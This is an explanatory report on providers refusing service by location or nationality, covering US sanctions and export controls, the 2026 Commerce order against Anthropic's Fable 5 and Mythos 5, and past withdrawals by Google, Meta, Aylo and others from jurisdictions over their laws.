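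A provider could combine two signals, such as IP address and billing address. If each were 95% accurate and their errors were unrelated, blocking only people whom both signals placed in the state would cut the number of wrongly excluded neighbours to 25,000 but miss 292,500 residents. Blocking anyone whom either signal placed there would miss only 7,500 residents but wrongly exclude 975,000 neighbours. In practice the errors would overlap, since someone who has just moved may have both an old phone number and an old billing address.

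A firm that fears a fine for serving a forbidden place has reason to block a user if either signal puts them there. A provider trying to put pressure on one legislature would probably block only when both signals agree, because wrongly blocking people in neighbouring states would anger customers who cannot vote in the target state. Checking driving licences would be more precise, but the provider would have to ask all thirteen million people for one, including the ten million it did not want to block.

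## When does the law order a provider to refuse people by country or nationality?

Providers wrote most of the rules that these checks enforce, but the law requires some refusals. In the United States, the Treasury runs sanctions and the Commerce Department runs export controls. Because both departments can fine a company for serving a prohibited customer but don't fine it for turning away too many people, firms often refuse people they could legally serve.

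### Embargoes and blocked owners

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, enforces near-total embargoes on Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the occupied Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. American companies need permission to supply services there, including chatbot accounts. The Iranian embargo depends on location and residence, so a US provider may sell a subscription to an Iranian citizen who has settled in Toronto. The Cuban rules apply by nationality but exempt Cubans who have moved abroad permanently.

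The Treasury permits some transactions for everyone in advance through published exceptions called general licences. In September 2022 it widened one so that American companies could offer Iranians many kinds of online communication tools and the cloud services that support them. That was two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It is unclear how far the licence would cover a general-purpose chatbot, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude Iran anyway.

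The Treasury also keeps a list of blocked people and companies around the world. The US law firm Fenwick says that under the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, any entity at least 50% owned by listed parties is also blocked. The 50% test applies separately at each level of ownership, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company. If the Treasury listed the Shanghai company in the earlier chain of 60% stakes from Shanghai through Singapore to Berlin, the Singapore and Berlin companies would therefore be blocked too.

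Anthropic's ownership rule sets its threshold at "more than 50%", while the Treasury's rule also covers a venture that a blocked company owns exactly half of. The difference matters for joint ventures, which partners often split equally. Anthropic's percentage test does not cover an equal split, though its broader wording about control might. In other respects Anthropic's rule covers far more firms. If a Berlin shop owned by an ordinary Shanghai retailer uses Claude, it breaks Anthropic's terms but not US sanctions.

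Civil liability under most US sanctions is strict, so the Treasury can fine a company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned place. BitGo, a US company that runs cryptocurrency wallets, paid $98,830 in 2020 because people in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had used its service. BitGo had recorded their IP addresses for security but had not used them to check where its customers were. An AI provider also records IP addresses, so it would find it hard to defend ignoring them.

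### Where the Commerce Department's ownership rule stands

The US Commerce Department's lists of restricted companies historically applied only to the companies named on them, so an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. On 30 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. Thompson Hine (2025), a US law firm, describes it as modelled on the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China.

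The rule is still suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September and linked it to talks on a broader deal with Beijing, so another extension is quite possible. Even during the suspension, a sale to a subsidiary would probably break the law if the subsidiary were acting as a front for its listed parent.

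| | Treasury | Commerce | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50% |
| Owners who count | Blocked people and companies | Companies on Commerce's lists and some on the Treasury's | Any company headquartered in an unsupported region |
| Control without majority ownership | Does not count | Does not count, but is a warning sign | Counts |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended | In force |

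If the Commerce rule returns, it will also give companies a reason to refuse customers whose ownership they can't establish. An exporter that knows a listed company holds a stake in a customer, but can't find out how large it is, will need a licence before supplying that customer. A provider is unlikely to seek a licence for a $20 subscription.

Anthropic announced its own ownership rule earlier in the month that Commerce announced its rule, and kept it in force while the Commerce rule was suspended. Anthropic's contract is therefore stricter than US export law for a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore.

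### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Export controls can also apply inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled plans to an Indian engineer in its office, the law counts that as an export to India.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains who counts as foreign. US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) do not count as foreign, so a French citizen with a green card may see the plans. For everyone else, the home country is the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

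It is much less clear that the rule covers people who use a hosted model. The weights are technology, and handing them to a foreign employee would probably be a release. But a user who asks Claude a question receives only an answer. The Harvard essay points out that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone was not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

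Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal something about the model. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule exempts the running version. This is a good answer under the text of the rule, though distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code.

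Another theory treats a model's answer, rather than access to the model, as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped somebody build a controlled hacking tool might therefore be an export itself. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for refusing to help a foreigner with a cover letter.

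Rozenshtein explains that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them to such use.

The government has meanwhile dropped the one control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November formally removed it. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides certain foreign companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It covers companies that have their headquarters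 or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so Commerce now uses a headquarters test much like Anthropic's. But the rule is aimed at companies that rent computing power, and it does not settle whether a question to a chatbot is an export.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that work on cyber defence. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His central demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

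Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

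Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the Act requires, and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

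The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the shutdown was worldwide because there was no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company's other models stayed available. Checking passports would not have been enough, because the order still let the nearly 13 million green card holders use the models, and a passport doesn't show whether a foreigner has a green card.

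Customers had just as little warning. Axios reported that automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. US companies that had built Fable 5 into their own tools also faced a legal risk. Greenberg Traurig advised clients that a deemed export could occur if their foreign employees used the model even indirectly. Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic's own foreign researchers might have included the people best placed to fix the problem.

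Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that, as far as it knew, the officials' evidence was only verbal. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things but were not restricted.

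Rozenshtein summarises a different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could reproduce the reported results, which supports its view that the order was disproportionate, although the evidence comes from its own tests. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged its safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

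Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The public evidence doesn't establish the motive.

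The controls ended in two steps, the first on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access to Mythos 5 therefore depended more on a person's employer than on their citizenship.

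The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on future model releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes legal software, sued the government on 23 June to have it struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The case ended in dismissal once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. Whether Commerce may treat the use of a hosted model as an export therefore remains unsettled.

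### Was it a withdrawal from Europe?

Many Europeans took the shutdown as an attack on their access to American technology. Fortune (2026) described it as the first use of the "kill switch" that some in Europe had feared. In France, Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called it a reminder that AI was a matter of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The Decoder reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that European experts were divided about what to do next.

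Americans lost the models at the same time as users elsewhere, which some coverage got wrong. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the order had forced Anthropic to cut off all non-US users, including Europeans.

Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington was not targeting Europe. Christakis notes that the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. When Anthropic declined, export control was the only legal tool readily available, and it applies only to foreigners. The government had no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. In the 1990s it had likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it.

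This reading fits the chronology better than the kill-switch theory does. Christakis still criticises the rule for sorting people by nationality regardless of what they did with the model. The rule denied Fable 5 to a French hospital's security team but did nothing to stop a criminal with a US passport. The Europeans were also right that one foreign government could deprive them of a model overnight, whatever its motive.

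It is hard to blame Anthropic for over-complying on the first night, when it risked criminal penalties and had no list of who was American. It could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to people who proved their status over the next 18 days, but the administration appears to have been content for the model to stay off for everyone.

### Earlier refusals that went beyond the law

Technology companies had misjudged the reach of sanctions before they sold AI models. In December 2018 Slack, a workplace messaging service, closed accounts that it linked to Iran and other embargoed places. Some belonged to people who lived in Canada, the United States or Europe and had only visited Iran. Slack blamed a new system that located users by IP address, and it denied selecting anyone by nationality. Within days it apologised and restored most of the accounts. It said it would in future block connections from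 embargoed places but would not close a traveller's account. Slack had treated an old connection as proof of where somebody lived. The same mistake could also explain why Claude accounts closed after Russian users showed their passports.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. They could still use public projects but lost access to private ones and paid features, and some complained that they had no chance to save their work. GitHub said that US law required the restrictions and that they depended on users' location, not their nationality.

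The company then applied to the Treasury for permission. In January 2021, after about two years, it announced a licence that let it restore full service in Iran, and it later obtained licences for more limited services in Syria and Crimea. So the law had required a company to refuse service only if it had no licence. A large firm with lawyers and time could get one, but a start-up with a few dozen Iranian users would have had little reason to try.

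Providers that over-comply can also apply one jurisdiction's rules in another. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds about 49%. A few days later Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara's staff. India had not joined the sanctions, and Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension.

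Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts before the end of the month. EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, which may explain its caution. But the sanctions on Nayara were still in force when Microsoft restored service, so it can hardly have believed that they required a complete cut-off. Firms in this position can face legal risk whether they refuse service or provide it, since some jurisdictions have blocking statutes, which forbid firms to obey another country's sanctions.

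The facts are less certain in the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries war crimes. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout a process that ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection.

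Both versions could be true if the court kept its contract while Khan lost one account, but it is unclear who closed that account. If Microsoft did, it applied the sanctions only to the person they named, which is much narrower than what Slack did. If the court did so to protect its contract, the caution came from the customer. European officials drew much the same lesson either way, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

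### Orders and choices

None of these companies set out to punish a population, so their conduct gives a provider little precedent for refusing one on its own initiative. A firm under orders can cite the order when a customer sues, and it can ask for a licence, as GitHub did. The public can also direct its anger at the government, as European politicians did in June. A firm that refuses people by choice has to defend that decision itself.

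The cases are better evidence of what a provider can do. Anthropic could turn everyone away within hours but could not separate Americans from foreigners. Nayara's quick success after going to court suggests that a large customer may have leverage an ordinary subscriber lacks.

In the invented case, the provider could not defend itself by citing sanctions or export controls if a citizen or green-card holder sued over losing the chatbot. The Treasury's embargoes apply to foreign territory, and export controls do not restrict what citizens and green-card holders may use within the country. Most residents of a US state belong to one of those groups.

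## What has happened when technology firms left places over their laws?

The provider in the invented case would resemble firms that left a place because they objected to its laws, since it would have no order to cite. Some of those firms left mainly because obeying would have cost too much, as Bluesky seems to have done in Mississippi. Others hoped that losing the service would make the government reconsider the law. The two motives can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a firm that left over cost would also benefit from repeal. But a firm applying pressure has a reason to tell its users whom to complain to.

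### An AI therapy app in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law against AI therapy. The state's licensing department presents it as protection for patients (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Under its central clause, no company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it (quoted in Rinehart, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, 2025). The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

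The law directly affected Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, which the company advertised as the first AI designed for therapy. Within days, Slingshot was turning away people who tried to sign up in Illinois. In a notice quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* (2025), the company said that the state was still working out its policy and that it had "decided not to operate in Illinois".

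By October the message was openly political. It urged Illinois users to email their legislators and complained of "misguided legislation" that banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots, the law's intended target, free to cause harm (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). The complaint had some substance, since patients can still turn to ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy, as law professor Sara Gerke points out in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*.

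A rival app, Earkick, stayed in Illinois and changed its website's wording from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". According to Quartz (2026), the law exempts self-help apps that are sold only as self-help. Slingshot could perhaps have done the same, but at some risk. Rinehart notes that the law also covers services meant to improve a person's mental health and gives little guidance on borderline products.

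The campaign had no visible effect on the law, which Quartz still listed as in force in July 2026. Both chambers had passed it unanimously, so Ash had no obvious allies in the legislature. Ash also had few users in Illinois. One of them, in an opinion piece for the radio station Cities 92.9, put their number at about 1,500, roughly one resident in 8,500. Gerke took the departure of some apps as a sign that the law was having an effect, and withdrawing a product puts little pressure on legislators who want it gone.

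Ash is the nearest AI precedent for the invented case, because its maker, Slingshot, cut off one state's residents and asked them to lobby for a different law. But Slingshot faced fines if it stayed and kept its advertising, while the invented provider could obey at modest cost. The two cases also differ in scale. A popular chatbot with millions of users in a state would at least get the legislature's attention, and Ash's failure is weak evidence of what would happen after that.

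Slingshot left the United Kingdom too. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT*, a health technology newsletter, reports that the company told British users the app would no longer be available because it might breach regulations. British rules give firms less room than American ones to avoid medical device regulation by calling such a product a wellness tool.

State laws can also hurt a small AI firm outside the state. Yara AI, another mental health chatbot, closed altogether in 2025. Its founder mainly blamed the technology, which struggled to detect changes in a user's condition. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down* (2025) reports that the Illinois law had also made it harder to raise money.

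Larger companies have more ways to influence a law before it passes, and a company that can write exemptions for its products has little need to leave. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), and nine of those laws take effect in 2027. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write such laws to exempt some of their key products.

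In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a judge for a temporary injunction against OpenAI that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, says that if the judge grants it, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there, but calls a statewide shutdown an extreme scenario.

### ChatGPT's four weeks off in Italy

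At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, told users it had done so at the regulator's request, and promised refunds to people who had subscribed in March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government but believed it was following privacy law.

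The regulator then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. It explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The law stayed the same, and in December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said it would contest. This wasn't a boycott, because OpenAI left under an order and returned by complying.

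*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italians suddenly lost access to the chatbot. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks.

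A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, gave little support for a drop of that size. The same economists found that without ChatGPT, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence of people getting around the block is more useful here. Italians had reason to get around it within days, even though ChatGPT was only four months old and few people's work depended on it.

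### Threats and missing features in the European Union

A month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Altman was asked in London about the EU's draft AI Act. He said he was worried that it might classify ChatGPT as high-risk, and that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused the industry of blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

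The final EU AI Act did not treat general-purpose chatbots as high-risk by default, which was what OpenAI wanted. Altman's public threat to leave the EU probably had little to do with that. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying EU officials on this point since 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the threat mostly caused irritation.

Apple stayed in the EU but announced in June 2024 that it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, there that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs, and told customers that complying could endanger their privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

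Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months after its American launch, although the Act had not changed. Apple withheld another feature, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and in September 2025 it asked for the Act's repeal, which the European Commission refused. Apple had some engineering and legal work to do before the launch, and the delay also gave it a useful argument in its public dispute with the Commission. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the delay.

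Meta similarly postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. The assistant launched there in March 2025 with fewer functions than in the United States. Meta also withheld its multimodal models from the EU, as its Llama licences show. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act and loosening some data rules, but European companies and the US government had also been pressing for this, so nobody can tell how much the missing products influenced the proposal.

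### Google News in Spain

Laws that make platforms pay for news have caused several of the clearest withdrawals. In 2014 Spain passed a law that entitled publishers to a fee, which they could not waive, when news aggregators displayed extracts from their articles. Spain ruled out waivers because of what had happened in Germany, where a similar law had let publishers license their extracts for free. When Google stopped showing extracts from the German publisher Axel Springer, Springer said its traffic from Google searches had dropped by 40%, and within two weeks it let Google show them again for free.

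Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. It told users that the service carried no advertising and could not sustain the fee. The publishers' association that had campaigned for the law then asked the authorities to stop Google from leaving.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, measured the effect on readers. They compared the browsing records of people who had used Google News with those of a synthetic control group, made up of non-users weighted so that their earlier reading resembled the users'. After Google News closed, its former users read about 20% less news overall, including on Google News itself, and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers bore most of this loss, while large ones saw no significant change. The readers replaced some of the news they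 used to read, but saw less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite sites covered poorly.

*What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) used visits to news sites instead of individual browsing records and found that visits fell by 8% to 14%, again with larger losses for small outlets. The law therefore harmed many of the publishers it was supposed to help, which should have given Google a strong case for repeal, but Google News stayed closed in Spain for seven and a half years. It returned in June 2022, after Spain implemented a 2019 EU copyright directive in a way that let publishers negotiate their own terms. Spain changed the law mainly because the EU required it to legislate again.

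### Facebook in Australia

Australia's government proposed a law in 2020 that would make Google and Facebook bargain with news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if they could not agree. Google warned in January 2021 that it would withdraw its search engine. Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft offered Bing as a replacement. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers.

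Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February 2021, the day after the bill passed the lower house. It stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news and stopped everyone else from sharing Australian news. It told users that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of its relationship with publishers. The block also removed the pages of health departments, fire services, charities and the national weather bureau, days before Australia began vaccinating people against Covid-19. Facebook called this a mistake. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' claims that Facebook had deliberately made the block too broad to gain leverage. Facebook denied this.

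Facebook and the government reached an agreement on 23 February, and news returned on the 26th. Parliament passed the law with amendments that required the Treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and required a period of mediation before any arbitration. The government has never applied the law to either company. Facebook signed several deals but let them lapse from 2024, after which Australia proposed a new charge on platforms that do not pay for news.

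Of these withdrawals, Facebook's came closest to working as pressure. In eight days it won the company valuable concessions. Both sides could claim victory because the publishers got their money, at least for three years.

### Meta in Canada

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023, with much the same purpose as Australia's law. The Act applies only to platforms that make news available, so a platform could avoid paying by carrying none. Meta, formerly Facebook, began removing news for Canadian users on 1 August. Anyone in Canada who tried to open a news outlet's page got a notice that the content was unavailable because of Canadian law. Later that month, wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, and politicians demanded that Meta restore news. Meta refused, but official pages stayed up this time, whereas some had gone down in Australia.

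The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, tracked the social media accounts of Canadian news outlets through the first year of the block. Its report *Old News, New Reality* (2024) found that the outlets had lost 85% of their engagement, such as likes and comments, on Facebook and Instagram. Engagement on other platforms did not make up for this loss, and the outlets' total engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had become inactive. Only 22% of Canadians surveyed knew about the block.

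The fall in engagement on Meta's own platforms follows almost automatically from the block, and engagement isn't the same as readership. The survey result may explain more about the politics, since ministers have little to fear from a block that most voters haven't noticed. Meta did not suffer much either. Early traffic estimates showed Canadians spending about as much time on Facebook as before.

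The content that replaced news in Canadian feeds may be worse. An article in Policy Options (2026) argues for repealing the Act partly because short videos and influencer commentary have taken journalism's place. Supporters of the Act could equally use this point against Meta.

Meta's block on news in Canada is still in place more than three years later. Google obtained an exemption from the Online News Act by promising C$100 million a year to Canadian news organisations, but Meta wants an exemption without paying. According to The Logic's *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act*, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, Rachel Curran, told a parliamentary committee that the company would gladly bring news back if Ottawa exempted it from compensating publishers.

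The government's position has softened, at least in private. In mid-January 2026 it had "no intention" of changing the law, according to Osman and Patriquin's *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (2026). By the end of the month it described itself as open to a deal, and paNOW's *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news* (2026) noted that the United States had named the law as a trade irritant.

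In November, Politico reported that Meta and the Canadian government had nearly reached a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) gives the reported terms. Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Online News Act. The report rests on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it.

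*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), published on MediaPolicy.ca, a critical blog on Canadian media policy, argues that Meta would give up almost nothing, because it already planned to seek deals to use news in its AI products. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), the trade union Unifor's 2 December letter to Miller, opposes an exemption. Curran had said in early November that she hoped the trade talks would bring news back by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads the remark as a pressure tactic and recalls that Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in 2025. If Meta does get its exemption, the US government will probably have done more to secure it than the three years without news.

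### Age checks in US states

Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has withdrawn from more jurisdictions than any other firm discussed here. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023. Pornhub complied, using the state's digital driving licence, and Aylo says the site's traffic there fell by about 80%. When Utah's law took effect that May, Aylo blocked the state instead. It later blocked most of the other states that passed similar laws, including Texas in March 2024 and Florida in January 2025.

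Visitors in Utah saw a video in which a performer, fully clothed, explained the decision and asked them to contact their representatives. Aylo wanted governments to pass a different law, under which phones and computers would verify age once instead of every site collecting identity documents. Aylo risked little by demanding this, because it stood to lose most of its traffic whether it complied or left, given what had happened in Louisiana.

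No state repealed its age-verification law in response to Pornhub's departure. About half the states had such a law by the end of 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version that June. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, called Pornhub's departure a success. Few politicians wanted to campaign for easier access to pornography, and users who lost access were unlikely to complain to their representatives under their own names.

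*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws against a weighted combination of states without them. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were down 51%. Searches for XVideos, a large rival that did not check ages, were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits and couldn't separate adults from children. But the pattern suggests that Aylo, Pornhub's owner, mostly sent its visitors to a competitor that ignored the law.

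Aylo also withdrew from France in June 2025 in protest at a similar rule. It returned about two weeks later, when a court suspended the rule, and left again in July after France's highest administrative court reversed the suspension. In this case the site's availability followed the law quite closely, though judges made the changes to the law.

Bluesky's block in Mississippi, from August to December 2025, was much less of a protest. The state could impose penalties of $10,000 per user, which a small company could hardly risk. According to EFF (2025), the digital rights group, the journal site Dreamwidth also blocked Mississippi, while Bluesky chose to comply with the age laws of South Dakota and Wyoming. Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025) reports that Bluesky was also introducing its new age check in Australia, so by then it could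 spread the cost over more users.

The biggest platforms neither left Mississippi nor announced any checks. When Mississippi Free Press asked Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X, none would say whether they were working on them, and Meta said it was assessing its options while the law went through the courts. A large firm can afford to wait for a ruling, but waiting is becoming riskier. In October 2026, two federal appeals courts let Florida and Georgia enforce laws restricting young people's use of social media (Mullin, 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*).

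### Google search in mainland China

Google had run a censored search engine for mainland China since 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems, partly to read the email of human rights activists, and that it would no longer censor results. It proposed talks with the Chinese government on whether it could legally run an uncensored search engine there. The government refused to allow one, and on 22 March Google began redirecting mainland users to its Hong Kong site. China's filters still blocked sensitive results before they reached those users.

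Google had about a third of the Chinese search market before the announcement, and its share fell steadily afterwards. Most users moved to the Chinese search engine Baidu. China blocked almost all of Google's services in 2014 and has kept its censorship rules. Google worked for a time on a new censored search engine. The project became public in 2018 and caused an outcry among employees, and Google later abandoned it. Leaving China cost Google a great deal of business and may have been right on principle, but the Chinese government had no reason to regret it, because it preferred a domestic company that it could supervise.

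### Why most governments stood firm

Australia gave way quickly partly because its bill had not yet passed. Ministers could amend it without admitting that an existing law had failed, and they cared more about getting publishers paid than about the exact text. A provider that demands repeal is asking for more, because legislators have already voted for the law and would look weak if they reversed it under pressure from a company.

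The effect of a withdrawal also depends on whether users have a substitute. Chinese users of Google had Baidu, and Pornhub's visitors had XVideos. Australians had no obvious replacement for Facebook as a place where their friends and their local fire service both posted. A chatbot provider's withdrawal would be more like Google's in China than Facebook's in Australia, because users could switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, unless the rivals left as well.

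Pressure also works badly if the government is happy to lose the service, as in Illinois and Texas, or if the public hardly notices, as in Canada. Meta's block has not won it an exemption, and it now hopes that US trade pressure will, though it has no deal yet. An AI firm fighting a US state law could also turn to the federal government. Scribner notes that federal law could override some state rules on AI, so lobbying Congress might work better than cutting off the state's residents.

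These cases probably understate what threats to leave can achieve. When a firm quietly warns legislators and they soften a bill, there is no withdrawal to study. Public withdrawals tend to happen after such warnings have failed and to involve the governments least inclined to listen.

| Withdrawal | Law at issue | How long | The law afterwards | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Illinois | Ban on AI therapy | From August 2025 | Unchanged in July 2026 | Compliance, then pressure |
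| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | Four weeks in 2023 | Unchanged; OpenAI complied | Regulator's order |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | Digital Markets Act | Five months behind the US | Unchanged | Cost and pressure, hard to separate |
| Google search, mainland China | Censorship | Since 2010 | Unchanged | Refusal to censor |
| Google News, Spain | Fee for news extracts | 2014 to 2022 | Replaced after an EU directive | Cost |
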